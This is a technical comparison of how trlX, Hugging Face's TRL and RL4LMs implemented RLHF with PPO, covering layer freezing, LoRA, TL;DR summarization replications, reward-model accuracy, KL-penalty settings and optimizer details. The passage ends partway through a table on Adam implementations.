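trlX's Hydra design saves memory by letting the policy and the reference model share most of their layers. It freezes the lower layers, which are then identical in both models, and keeps two copies of the upper layers. One copy learns and gives the policy's probabilities. The other stays as it was and gives the reference model's. With 32 layers and 8 of them trainable, Hydra stores 24 shared layers and two sets of 8, or 40 in total, instead of 64. It also needs no gradients for the shared layers.

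Havrilla and colleagues measured the effect of freezing layers on a sentiment task, using models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters. Each run took 6,000 steps with a batch size of 32 on eight A100 processors. They could freeze about half the layers before the best achievable reward dropped. For the larger models, freezing cut memory use by nearly 50% without reducing reward. Training only the last two layers hurt larger models more than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that most task-specific computation in large models happens in the middle layers.

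The TL;DR policies froze well over that safe half of their layers. According to the paper's text, eight layers stayed trainable, which is a quarter of the 32 in Pythia 6.9B and less than a fifth of the 44 in GPT-NeoX-20B. The settings table in the appendix instead lists eight frozen layers. Summarization is probably harder to learn than sentiment, so the large policies might have improved with more trainable layers, but the paper doesn't test this on TL;DR. The team also observed that on harder tasks, freezing layers keeps the policy closer to its starting point, sometimes so close that the KL penalty becomes unnecessary, but the paper gives no measurements of this effect.

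Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also saves memory. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a small correction, the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. On the sentiment task, rank 1 in every layer was enough to reach the maximum reward. On the 6.9B model, LoRA trained 0.03% of the parameters and cut memory use to a third. The notes for version 0.4, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, report a smaller saving in an earlier test, with about 30% less memory and 20% less time for the same performance.

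LoRA also sped up ILQL on the dialogue task. The 6.9B model reached its best reward in 58 minutes instead of 286 on the same number of GPUs, and that reward was slightly higher (−1.68 against −1.77). These results made RLHF more practical for people with little hardware, though high scores from a film-review classifier are easy to achieve. CarperAI advises users who run out of memory to start with every transformer layer frozen and unfreeze layers as memory allows.

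### Which replication came first

Havrilla and colleagues describe trlX's examples as the first known open-source replications of several well-known RLHF models. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were the first to openly reproduce the scaling behaviors in OpenAI's summarization work. Both can be true, but trlX has the stronger claim to the first open version of the method at this scale, because CarperAI's tutorial on Weights & Biases, which covers the whole procedure from SFT to PPO, dates from January 2023.

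Scaling behavior means that larger models do better, including on the win rate over human summaries. trlX's evaluation can't show this, even with four sizes, because it compares each policy with its own SFT version. A 20B policy might beat its SFT version by no more than a 1.4B policy does and still write far better summaries. Because the policies share a single reward model, their results also can't show how larger reward models affect training.

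Huang and colleagues trained reward models and policies at three sizes and compared all the policies with the same human-written summaries, so their claim to the scaling result holds. But they used GPT-3.5 to judge the summaries, whereas trlX used people. Neither project repeated OpenAI's main measurement, in which people choose between a model's summary and the author's own.

Development of trlX ended soon after the paper appeared in December 2023. The last release, 0.7.0, seems to date from June 2023, the date on the library's Zenodo archive entry by Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues. The README in CarperAI's repository cites the paper, and the last code push was more than two years old by June 2026, so the final changes came between about December 2023 and the middle of 2024. The repository still had 99 open issues.

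## TL;DR summarization in TRL, from a reward-model script to a full PPO example

TRL's first TL;DR script, from 2023, covered only the middle stage of OpenAI's procedure. It trained a reward model on human comparisons but did not include the SFT or PPO stages. TRL added a PPO example on TL;DR in 2024, after Huang and colleagues had reproduced OpenAI's procedure and Hugging Face had built a new PPO trainer based on their work.

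### The 2023 reward model

Hugging Face's *Summarization Example* reports that a small GPT-2 reached "slightly over 60%" accuracy on validation comparisons, and calls this "aligned with results from the paper". Checking that claim takes some extrapolation, because the small GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and the smallest reward model in OpenAI's scaling experiment had 160 million.

OpenAI's 1.3B reward model agreed with labelers on 67.5% of pairs from a supervised model. GPT-2 is about 3.4 doublings smaller, so at OpenAI's average gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size, a GPT-2 reward model should reach about 61%. Huang and colleagues' 1B model scored lower, 62.8% on the released validation data, and starting from that score the same calculation gives about 57% for GPT-2. TRL's figure is close to the first estimate and above the second, so "aligned" is a fair description. The comparison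 is a loose test, though, because the two estimates are four points apart and guessing gets 50%.

The sample commands also depart from OpenAI's recipe by starting from plain GPT-2, while OpenAI started its reward models from SFT models. A comment above the commands advises users who want to follow the paper closely to fine-tune GPT on summarization first. Without that stage, the model has to learn from the comparisons alone both what a summary of a Reddit post looks like and which summaries people prefer. Hugging Face gives no accuracy for a model that started from SFT, so it is unknown how much skipping this stage affects accuracy.

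A second command trains GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 16 A100 GPUs. Its accuracy would have been a better test of the script because the model is close in size to OpenAI's 1.3B reward model, but the page has no result for it.

### Why the validation pairs are hard

Huang and colleagues provide a more reliable reference. They trained Pythia reward models of three sizes from SFT models, using four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. They tested the reward models on Reddit posts and on news articles absent from the training data, and compared the models' choices with GPT-3.5's.

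| Reward model | Accuracy on TL;DR | Accuracy on news | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 37% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy was higher on the training comparisons than on the validation ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the way OpenAI's data is split. The summaries in the training split come from 47 pairings of policies, and those in the validation split from 241. A reward model can do well on the training split partly by learning the typical faults of a few models, but this helps less with summaries from models absent from its training data. OpenAI had similarly found that its reward models were less accurate on pairs from a PPO-trained policy.

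Accuracy also depends on how strongly the labeler felt. The validation data has a number from 1 to 9 for each comparison:

| Labeler's number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B accuracy | 69% | 67% | 64% | 58% | 56% | 57% | 61% | 69% |
| 6.9B accuracy | 80% | 72% | 67% | 59% | 58% | 66% | 70% | 77% |

Huang and colleagues treat the number as a confidence rating, with 9 the highest, and remark that the models do surprisingly well on pairs rated 1. A simpler explanation is that these are OpenAI's nine-point preference ratings. On that scale, 1 would mean a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other. The missing value, 5, would mean a tie. Accuracy would be high at both ends because one summary in those pairs is clearly better.

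If so, the reward models err more often on pairs that people also found close. This helps explain how a reward model that is right only 63% of the time can still be useful for PPO. Misranking two nearly equal summaries does little harm, and PPO trains on many thousands of scores.

### A new trainer under the old name

Until 2024, TRL's PPO trainer still worked as it had for film reviews. The user's program generated and scored the responses, then called the *step* function to run the PPO update. The suggested rewards on Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page for version 0.11.0 include the length of a text and BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation. The company called this trainer "heavily inspired by" OpenAI's summarization work, but its default settings still named the IMDB dataset and the film-review classifier.

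Hugging Face added a second PPO trainer, PPOv2, as an experiment in version 0.9.3. The release notes, reprinted in NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.9.3*, describe it as "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation". In version 0.11.0, Hugging Face marked the old trainer for removal "to provide a consistent API across TRL's trainers", according to the notes on NewReleases. In version 0.12.0, it deleted the old trainer and renamed PPOv2 to PPO, as NewReleases' *Major and breaking changes* records. A program that uses TRL's *PPOTrainer* therefore runs very different code from version 0.12.0 onward than it did before.

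| | Old trainer | New trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Training loop | Written by the user | Inside the trainer |
| Reward | Any number the user supplies | Score from a reward model that TRL runs |
| Value function | Extra output on the policy | Separate model |
| β | Adjusted toward a KL target by default | Fixed |
| Response length | Set by the user's code | 53 tokens by default |
| Missing EOS token | Left to the user | Optional penalty |

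The right-hand column largely follows Huang and colleagues. The default limit of 53 tokens also comes from their work, and is OpenAI's 48-token limit for human-written summaries recounted with Pythia's tokenizer instead of GPT-2's. TRL cuts answers off at this limit, after a few dozen words, so anyone who needs longer answers has to raise it. In the current version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page, the sampling temperature and learning rate also match Huang and colleagues'. One exception is the Adam optimizer's epsilon, which is 10⁻⁸ in TRL and 10⁻⁵ in their code.

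The separate value model brings TRL closer to OpenAI's 2020 design, but PPO now requires four models in memory. At two bytes per parameter, four 6.9B models take up about 55 gigabytes, before counting gradients and optimizer states. At that size, Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory even with eight H100 GPUs.

The bigger loss for many users was the free choice of reward. The new trainer is much closer to OpenAI's summarization code, but it requires a reward model in Hugging Face's format, so users can no longer use a word counter or a call to an outside classifier without extra work. Von Werra's film-review notebook, TRL's first example, depends on the *step* function of the old trainer, which TRL no longer includes. Running the notebook now requires either an old version of TRL or a rewrite.

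### Penalizing unfinished summaries

Hugging Face also changed how the new trainer treats a summary that reaches the length limit without an EOS token. In 2024, the company recommended on its *PPOv2 Trainer* page that users replace such a summary's score with a fixed value. It now recommends subtracting a fixed amount instead, which is 1 point in the TL;DR example.

These two rules can have very different effects. Huang and colleagues print the scores that a 1B reward model gives at each token of a summary ending in "leave me alone?" The score is −4.63 at "leave" and 0.65 at the EOS token. If the length limit had cut this summary off at "leave", replacing the score with −1, the value they suspect OpenAI used, would have raised it, while subtracting 1 would have lowered it to −5.63.

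For an unfinished summary with a score of 3, replacement gives −1 and subtraction gives 2, so subtraction is milder in this case. An advantage of subtraction is that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores no longer changes the size of the penalty relative to them. But it still relies on a score from a position where the reward model wasn't trained to give one, because the training loss uses only the score at the EOS token. Huang and colleagues found that scores before the EOS token are almost always negative, so unfinished summaries usually get low rewards under the new rule.

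### The 1B run

The TL;DR example on Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page trains a 1B Pythia model with the script *ppo_tldr.py*. The command specifies:

- 1 million episodes, as in OpenAI's paper
- a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶
- 16 prompts per processor at a time, with four such groups in each batch
- a penalty of 1 for a missing EOS token
- an evaluation every 100 steps on the validation posts.

On eight processors, this gives a run of about 1,950 batches of 512, the batch size OpenAI used for its 1.3B model. The defaults the command leaves unchanged, such as a β of 0.05 and four rounds of updates per batch, also match OpenAI's.

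The command downloads its SFT and reward models from Huang and colleagues instead of training them. This makes the example a good test of the new PPO code, because a failure could not come from a reward model badly trained with TRL. The example does not test how well TRL's own tools for SFT and reward modeling would work on this task.

Hugging Face publishes training curves for several measurements, including reward, KL, entropy and the number of EOS tokens. The plotting command selects only TRL's own run, without OpenAI's curves for comparison, so the example doesn't meet the strictest standard for a match. The page also links to the same Weights & Biases log as it did in June 2024, before Hugging Face changed the EOS penalty, so today's command runs slightly different code from the published run.

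For debugging, Hugging Face advises users to watch the reward after the KL penalty, which "should keep going up" if training works. It also went up in Huang and colleagues' two failed 1B runs. KL reached about 50 and 85, which at a β of 0.05 reduced the reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points, but the reward model's scores rose by more. Reading a few samples would have revealed the failure, because the policy had learned to write whole sentences without spaces, including one that began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

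The new trainer prints samples during training. One logged summary is of a post about someone taking revenge on their mother for having the TV on too loud. The summary reads well and scores 6.84, but nearly all of it is copied from the post. Its first sentence repeats the title, and its second copies a clause that ends "with the bass cranked up as high as it could go". It leaves out the ending, in which the mother turns off the internet. One sample can't show how often the model copies, but this one resembles the output of OpenAI's "smart copiers" from 2019.

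### TRL's win rates beside OpenAI's

Hugging Face has published two sets of win rates for its 1B PPO example, both against the summaries Reddit users wrote. In 2024, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, it reported 34.4% for the SFT model and 52.8% after PPO. The current page lists 33.0% and 64.7%, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

PPO clearly helped in both cases. The 2024 evaluation used 1,000 summaries from each model, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, far less than the 18-point gain. It is less certain that the PPO model beat the human summaries, since 52.8% is within 3 points of an even split.

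The improvement from 52.8% to 64.7% is harder to interpret because the judge changed and the two pages name different copies of the PPO model, which may not have the same parameters. The SFT result hardly changed, so either GPT-4o mini rates PPO's style higher than GPT-3.5 does, or the second PPO model is better.

A third judge, GPT-4, gives lower numbers. In Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), it preferred the 1B SFT model's summaries only 21.3% of the time. That model also came from Huang and colleagues and is probably the same one. The post introduces RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), an alternative to PPO that needs no value function, and reports its results on the same task.

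| Model | Judge | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 1.3B, PPO | Hired labelers | – | 61% |
| OpenAI 6.7B, PPO | Hired labelers | – | 70% |
| TRL 1B, PPO (2024) | GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 52.8% |
| TRL 1B, PPO (current page) | GPT-4o mini | 33.0% | 64.7% |
| TRL 1B, RLOO | GPT-4 | 21.3% | 40.1% |
| TRL 6.9B, RLOO | GPT-4 | – | 78.7% |

TRL's 64.7% is higher than OpenAI's 61%, but this doesn't show that TRL's smaller model writes better summaries. Huang and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-3.5, to compare summaries from their own models and from OpenAI's released 1.3B model with the human summaries. They report that their 2.8B and 6.9B models did better than OpenAI's, but don't claim this for their 1B models. TRL's PPO run used one of their 1B SFT models and one of their 1B reward models, so it would be surprising if the resulting model did better than OpenAI's.

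The gain from PPO is easier to compare than the final win rate, because the same judge rates the model before and after PPO. If each model has a single quality score, as in the earlier calculation for trlX, the 2024 figures imply that TRL's PPO model would beat its SFT model about 68% of the time. The current figures imply about 79%. Havrilla and colleagues' annotators preferred trlX's larger PPO models over SFT more than 70% of the time. TRL's gain is similar, but the estimate varies by 11 points depending on the judge or checkpoint.

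Summary length may account for some of the gain. Huang and colleagues found that PPO made summaries longer and that GPT-3.5 preferred long ones, though PPO still beat SFT among summaries of similar length. They also tried whitening the rewards, here dividing them by their spread within a batch without moving the mean to zero. This shortened the summaries and lowered the win rate, but it made little difference to the win rate at equal length. TRL leaves this whitening off by default and gives no win rates adjusted for length.

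A reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 on existing summary pairs did not predict the result of PPO. Huang and colleagues' 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 37% of the time, worse than chance. A policy trained with such a model should do worse when GPT-3.5 is the judge, yet TRL's policy gained 18 points. The pairs in the agreement test may differ from the summaries that PPO produces, or something may have gone wrong in the test at the 1B size.

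TRL's example is also a single run at the size where two of Huang and colleagues' runs had failed. Hugging Face also planned a 6.9B run, with 100,000 episodes instead of a million. The 2024 page lists it as unfinished because other jobs took the hardware, and the current page doesn't mention it. The example therefore matches the direction of OpenAI's result at one size, but doesn't show whether the results of TRL's PPO trainer improve with scale.

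### PPO in TRL today

By the time PPOv2 took over the PPO name, Hugging Face was already promoting RLOO as a more efficient method. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four responses get rewards of 1, 2, 5 and 8, the first has an advantage of 1 minus 5, or −4. This comparison replaces the value function, so only three models have to stay in memory. Hugging Face reports that RLOO used 50–70% less memory than PPO and ran two to three times as fast.

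In TRL, RLOO was more sensitive than PPO to rounding error. When the code calculates a response's probability twice in a low-precision number format, the results differ slightly even if the policy hasn't changed. PPO handles each token separately, and these differences caused clipping to discard about 3% of its training data. RLOO sums the differences over the whole response, so clipping discarded 20–40%. RLOO still did well on TL;DR.

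TRL 1.0, released in March 2026, includes SFT, reward modeling, RLOO, DPO (which trains directly on human comparisons) and GRPO among its stable trainers. Like RLOO, GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt. Hugging Face recommends it as more memory-efficient than PPO and notes that DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. The current TRL documentation lists PPO as experimental, which means Hugging Face may change or remove it in any release.

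Hugging Face decides which methods to make stable by weighing how many people use them against the work of maintaining them, so the label is not a judgment on PPO's results. It also explains that training has moved toward tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer without a learned reward model. GRPO accepts ordinary functions as rewards, much as TRL's first PPO trainer did, so a film-review classifier would be easier to use with GRPO than with TRL's current PPO trainer.

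New development has continued in the same direction. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a feature added in September, in version 1.14, that lets GRPO generate text and train on separate machines. The documentation still uses the TL;DR example as PPO's benchmark, with the same 1B model and 64.7% win rate.

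## PPO settings the three libraries kept or changed

The three libraries' example runs used different models, texts and rewards but similar PPO settings. TRL took many of its values from OpenAI's 2019 project. trlX began as a fork of TRL and kept many of its values. RL4LMs developed from a general reinforcement-learning library, and its settings differ most.

A setting copied into a new setup can have a different effect. The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward, the effect of a KL target depends on the length of the text, and the effect of a learning rate depends on how many texts go into each update. The policy's clip range, however, limits a ratio of probabilities, so 0.2 means the same thing with any reward.

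### The settings side by side

The TRL column below lists library defaults, taken from *Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for version 0.1.1. The other columns give the settings of particular runs: those in OpenAI's two papers, a trlX example from January 2023 that trained GPT-J on film-review sentiment, the TL;DR runs in the trlX paper of December 2023, and RL4LMs' film-review runs of October 2022. A dash means the source gives no value or the setting does not apply.

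| | OpenAI 2019 | OpenAI 2020 | TRL 0.1.1 defaults | trlX sentiment example | trlX TL;DR | RL4LMs film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (style), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ at the start | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 1,024 (style), 512 (summaries) | 512 (1.3B), 256 (6.7B) | 256 | 16 | 256 | 1,280 tokens |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
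| Policy clip range | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Value clip range | – | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Value-loss weight | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 or 0.99 |
| λ | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.15 at the start (style), 0.03 (TL;DR) | 0.05 | 0.2 at the start | 0.2 at the start | 0.005 or 0.01 | 0.1 at the start |
| Fixed or adaptive β | Adaptive (style), fixed (summaries) | Fixed | Adaptive | Adaptive | Unclear | Adaptive |
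| KL target | 6 or 10 nats (style) | – | 6 nats | 6 nats | 6 nats | 0.02 to 0.1 nats per token |
| Horizon | 10,000 (style) | – | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | – |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 (style, TL;DR) | – | Left to the user | Temperature 1, top 70% of probability | – | 50 likeliest tokens |

TRL's four passes, discount of 1, KL target and horizon clearly come from OpenAI. Its starting KL coefficient of 0.2 is slightly higher than the 0.15 in OpenAI's style scripts, and the documentation gives no reason for the change. The trlX example also starts at 0.2, which suggests that it follows TRL rather than OpenAI. In version 0.4.1, Hugging Face's *Trainer* page still listed the same TRL defaults for every setting in the table.

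The setting λ controls how PPO estimates advantages. At each token, PPO computes how much better the result was than the value function had predicted one step earlier. A token's advantage is the sum of these errors from that token onward, with each error multiplied by λ once for every token it lies ahead (and by γ, when γ is below 1). With λ at 0.95 and γ at 1, an error at the end of a 48-token summary counts for 9% of its size in the first token's advantage. Lowering γ to 0.95 would shrink it by the same factor, but would also change the training goal by giving less weight to the final score. Lowering λ changes only the estimate, making it rely more on the value function.

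The value-loss weight sets how strongly errors in the value function affect training. It matters most when the value function shares layers with the policy, as in TRL and trlX, because both losses then update the same parameters. RL4LMs uses two separate networks, and its AdamW optimizer largely cancels constant factors in the gradients, so its weight of 0.5 should matter less than it would with shared layers. OpenAI's papers don't give a weight, and none of the three library teams explains its choice.

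The value clip range, measured in the same units as the reward, limits how far a value estimate can usefully move in one batch. OpenAI had scaled its 2019 reward model's outputs to a standard deviation of 1. TRL's film-review rewards ran from below −2 to above 2, so a clip range of 0.2 would be a tighter limit for TRL.

### Where TRL's learning rate came from

Von Werra's film-review run used a learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks. In TRL versions 0.1.1 and 0.4.1, the documentation listed this value as the default, but the function's actual default was 10⁻⁵. A later Hugging Face configuration file set the default to 1.41 × 10⁻⁵.

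The learning rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁵ multiplied by the square root of 2, probably because OpenAI scaled the rate for a larger batch. In *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, gwern (2019) adapted OpenAI's released code to compose folk tunes. The lines deleted in gwern's patch show that OpenAI's code used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 512. (A comment in the patch gives the original rate as 5 × 10⁻⁵, but that was the reward model's rate.) The style runs in OpenAI's paper used twice that batch size. A common rule of thumb multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size, which gives 1.41 × 10⁻⁵. The summarization runs don't fit this rule, since they used 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ with a batch size of 512.

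By the same rule, TRL's batch of 256 would call for a learning rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The actual mismatch was much larger, because TRL updated the model after every text, while OpenAI used the whole batch for each update. TRL 0.4.1 still updated after every text by default, but the later configuration file sets both the batch and the number of texts per update to 128. With four passes over 20,000 texts, TRL would have made about 80,000 updates under the older defaults but only about 630 under the newer ones. A user who upgraded without changing any settings could therefore get much gentler training at a similar learning rate.

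According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI chose its 2020 learning rates "based on small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. trlX's learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on TL;DR is close to the 7 × 10⁻⁶ OpenAI used for its largest policy. Havrilla and colleagues list the learning rate among the settings that most affected performance, but do not report a comparison of different values.

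OpenAI also lowered the learning rate to zero over the course of training. RL4LMs kept it constant, as did TRL unless the user supplied a schedule. In the trlX sentiment example, as published by Havrilla and colleagues, the rate starts at 10⁻⁵ but the schedule's "minimum" is 10⁻⁴, so the rate would rise tenfold over 10,000 steps. Another of their configurations, for a test of a memory-saving optimizer, starts at 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and has the same minimum. The high minimum is probably a mistake, since schedules of this type normally lower the rate.

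### How the adaptive KL controller works

With a fixed β, the policy's final distance from the reference model depends on the reward and the random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended with very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, they therefore set a KL target and adjusted β automatically to reach it.

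Huang and colleagues reproduce the rule from OpenAI's code. After each batch of n texts, the program computes

error = KL / target − 1, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + error · n / horizon)

β rises when KL is above the target, which penalizes further drift more heavily, and falls when KL is below it. A larger horizon makes β change more slowly.

With TRL's defaults, the KL coefficient β starts at 0.2, the target KL is 6, the horizon is 10,000 and each batch has 256 texts. Suppose the measured KL is 12. Dividing it by the target and subtracting 1 gives 1, which TRL caps at 0.2. The batch size divided by the horizon is 0.0256, so TRL multiplies β by 1 + 0.2 · 0.0256 = 1.00512, which raises it to about 0.201 after one batch. If KL stays at 12, β takes about 136 batches to double to 0.4.

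| Measured KL | Error after the limit | β multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.99488 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6.6 | 0.1 | 1.00256 |
| 7.2 | 0.2 | 1.00512 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 1.00512 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 1.00512 |

With this limit, the controller reacts no faster to a KL of 60 than to one of 7.2. A single strange batch therefore can't change β much, but the controller also can't respond quickly when a policy is drifting badly.

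Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives the same rule for adjusting β, with a constant of 0.1 in place of n / horizon. This is nearly the same value, since OpenAI's style tasks used batches of 1,024, which divided by a horizon of 10,000 gives 0.1024. TRL's smaller batches make each adjustment a quarter as large, but β still needs about 35,000 texts to double with either batch size.

The main difference is the length of training. OpenAI trained on 2 million texts, enough for the KL coefficient β to double more than 50 times. TRL's default run, like the film-review rerun, used 20,000 texts, over which β can grow by at most half. In a run this short, the starting value of β mattered far more than the KL target, and it was one of the few KL settings that TRL had changed.

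The same target also becomes stricter as texts get longer. A target of 6 nats allows 0.03 nats per token over a 200-token answer, compared with 0.25 over OpenAI's 24-token continuations. gwern had raised the target to 25 for tunes of up to 256 tokens, which is still stricter per token than OpenAI's setting. RL4LMs avoids the problem by setting its target per token.

OpenAI used a fixed β for summarization in both papers, including 0.1 on news articles in 2019. TRL's default of an adaptive β therefore follows OpenAI's style experiments rather than its summarization work.

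### trlX's weak penalty on TL;DR

trlX departs furthest from OpenAI in its KL coefficient for summarization. Havrilla and colleagues give it as 0.005 in the main text and 0.01 in an appendix table, a tenth or a fifth of OpenAI's 0.05.

The main text is probably the better guide, because it says the appendix settings apply to all runs unless otherwise noted, and the section on TL;DR notes a different value. The table also lists an SFT learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the paper's dialogue experiments but not its TL;DR runs. However, the appendix says the coefficient "can be relaxed" for dialogue but is important for summarization. That would fit a higher value on TL;DR, yet the main text gives 0.005 for both tasks. The table's KL target of 6 is also hard to interpret, because a target has no use if β is constant. The text calls the penalty constant for dialogue but doesn't say so for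 TL;DR.

The coefficient sets the price of drift in points of reward:

| β | Cost of a KL of 10 | Cost of a KL of 50 | Cost of a KL of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The last two columns correspond roughly to the drift in Huang and colleagues' two failed 1B runs. Since the reward model predicts log odds, the penalties can also be converted into predicted preferences. At OpenAI's β, a drift of 50 nats increases the total reward only if the reward model predicts that people will prefer the new summary to the old one at least 92% of the time. At a β of 0.005, 56% is enough. The weaker penalty therefore allows the policy to move far from the reference model for small gains in predicted preference, where those predictions are least reliable.

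These figures hold only if both projects measure reward on the same scale. trlX divides its rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which can make a given β stronger relative to the original scores. The paper doesn't report that standard deviation, but it would have to be about 10 points for a β of 0.005 to be equivalent to 0.05, or about 5 points for a β of 0.01.

Other settings limited drift in trlX. Most layers of the larger policies stayed frozen, which tends to keep KL low, and Havrilla and colleagues stopped training early. In their dialogue experiments, policies overfitted heavily to the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak. Larger batches also helped because they required fewer updates for the same number of prompts.

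In the paper, the team doesn't explain how it decided when to stop training on TL;DR. If it used the reward model's score, as CarperAI had in its earlier GPT-J run, early stopping would have given little protection against overoptimization. The later TRL configuration file has a similarly named option, off by default, that ends only the passes over a single batch if the policy has moved too far.

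Havrilla and colleagues don't explain why they chose a coefficient of 0.005 and report no TL;DR runs with other values. The larger PPO models still did well in the human evaluation, so the weak penalty evidently didn't ruin those policies. A stronger penalty might have produced better summaries, but OpenAI's experiment with progressively weaker penalties doesn't show what value would be best for a policy with mostly frozen layers. In the trlX tutorial on Weights & Biases, CarperAI gives much the same reason as OpenAI for having a penalty but no guidance on its size.

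### Sampling, discounting and the evidence behind the changes

OpenAI lowered the temperature in 2019 to improve sample quality. It built the change into the starting model by dividing the model's raw scores for each token by 0.7, so the policy and the reference model both used the lower temperature. When Huang and colleagues left this division out of the probability calculation in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

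TRL left sampling to the user, and von Werra's film-review run used a temperature of 1, which makes the samples more varied and avoids the mismatch that Huang and colleagues found. The trlX sentiment example also uses a temperature of 1, but it samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. The configuration gives no reason for this cutoff. The measured KL will be biased if the code removes unlikely tokens when it samples but not when it computes probabilities, because the KL formula requires texts sampled from the policy itself.

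RL4LMs also samples from only the 50 most likely tokens, but its developers, Ramamurthy and colleagues, tested the effect of sampling. They found that a policy needs the same sampling method in training and testing. When the methods differed, the policy earned high rewards during training but scored poorly in testing, especially in machine translation.

The RL4LMs team also tested its two main departures from OpenAI, the discount factor and the per-token KL target, with five random seeds for each value. It published no such test for its learning rate, which is about a fourteenth of OpenAI's for style tasks, or for adding a fifth pass over each batch. The value-loss weight and the discount factor of 0.99 in its appendix may be carried over from stable-baselines3, the general library that RL4LMs is built on.

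The published reasons for TRL's and trlX's PPO settings are mostly practical, such as von Werra's shortage of memory. Havrilla and colleagues wrote that batches of at least 128 made results more stable, but they gave no figures.

Many of these values have since spread to other software. The documentation of Swift, a later library for fine-tuning language models, lists clip ranges of 0.2, a value-loss weight of 0.1, a discount of 1 and a λ of 0.95, all as in early TRL. Swift's default KL coefficient is 0.05, the value OpenAI used for summarization in 2020.

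## Differences in code that a settings list does not show

Two PPO programs with identical settings can train differently. Huang, Liu and von Werra found several reasons for this in 2023, when they rewrote OpenAI's 2019 program in PyTorch and checked it against the original. Huang and colleagues described more reasons in their 2024 work on TL;DR.

### Adam's first steps

OpenAI's 2019 program used TensorFlow's version of Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into parameter updates. The three libraries run on PyTorch, whose version of Adam differs in one small term.

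For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It divides m by √v, so most parameters move by about the learning rate α in each early update, whatever the size of their gradients. A small constant ε in the denominator prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides m by 1 − b₁ᵗ and v by 1 − b₂ᵗ, where t is the number of updates so far and the decay rates b₁ and b₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999.

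PyTorch corrects both averages before it adds ε:

step = α · [m / (1 − b₁ᵗ)] / [√(v / (1 − b₂ᵗ)) + ε]

TensorFlow adds ε to the uncorrected √v and puts the correction in front:

step = α · [√(1 − b₂ᵗ) / (1 − b₁ᵗ)] · m / (√v + ε)

Multiplying the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by √(1 − b₂ᵗ) puts it in the same form:

step = α · [√(1 − b₂ᵗ) / (1 − b₁ᵗ)] · m / (√v + ε · √(1 − b₂ᵗ))

The only remaining difference is the factor that multiplies ε in PyTorch. It is 3% at the first update, 10% at the tenth, 31% at the hundredth and 80% at the thousandth. Early in training, PyTorch therefore divides by a smaller number, which makes its steps larger.

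The difference is large only for parameters whose gradients are not much bigger than ε. At the first update, the steps are these shares of the learning rate:

| Gradient | TensorFlow, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁵ | PyTorch, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.3% | 9% | 99% |

The last column probably describes early TRL. According to Hugging Face, the trainer in version 0.4.1 creates an Adam optimizer with the learning rate from the configuration. The configuration has no setting for ε, so PyTorch's default of 10⁻⁸ presumably applies.

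To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program. They trained on the same data with PyTorch's Adam and with a PyTorch copy of TensorFlow's Adam, then compared the policies after two passes.

| After two passes | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's Adam | Copy of TensorFlow's Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
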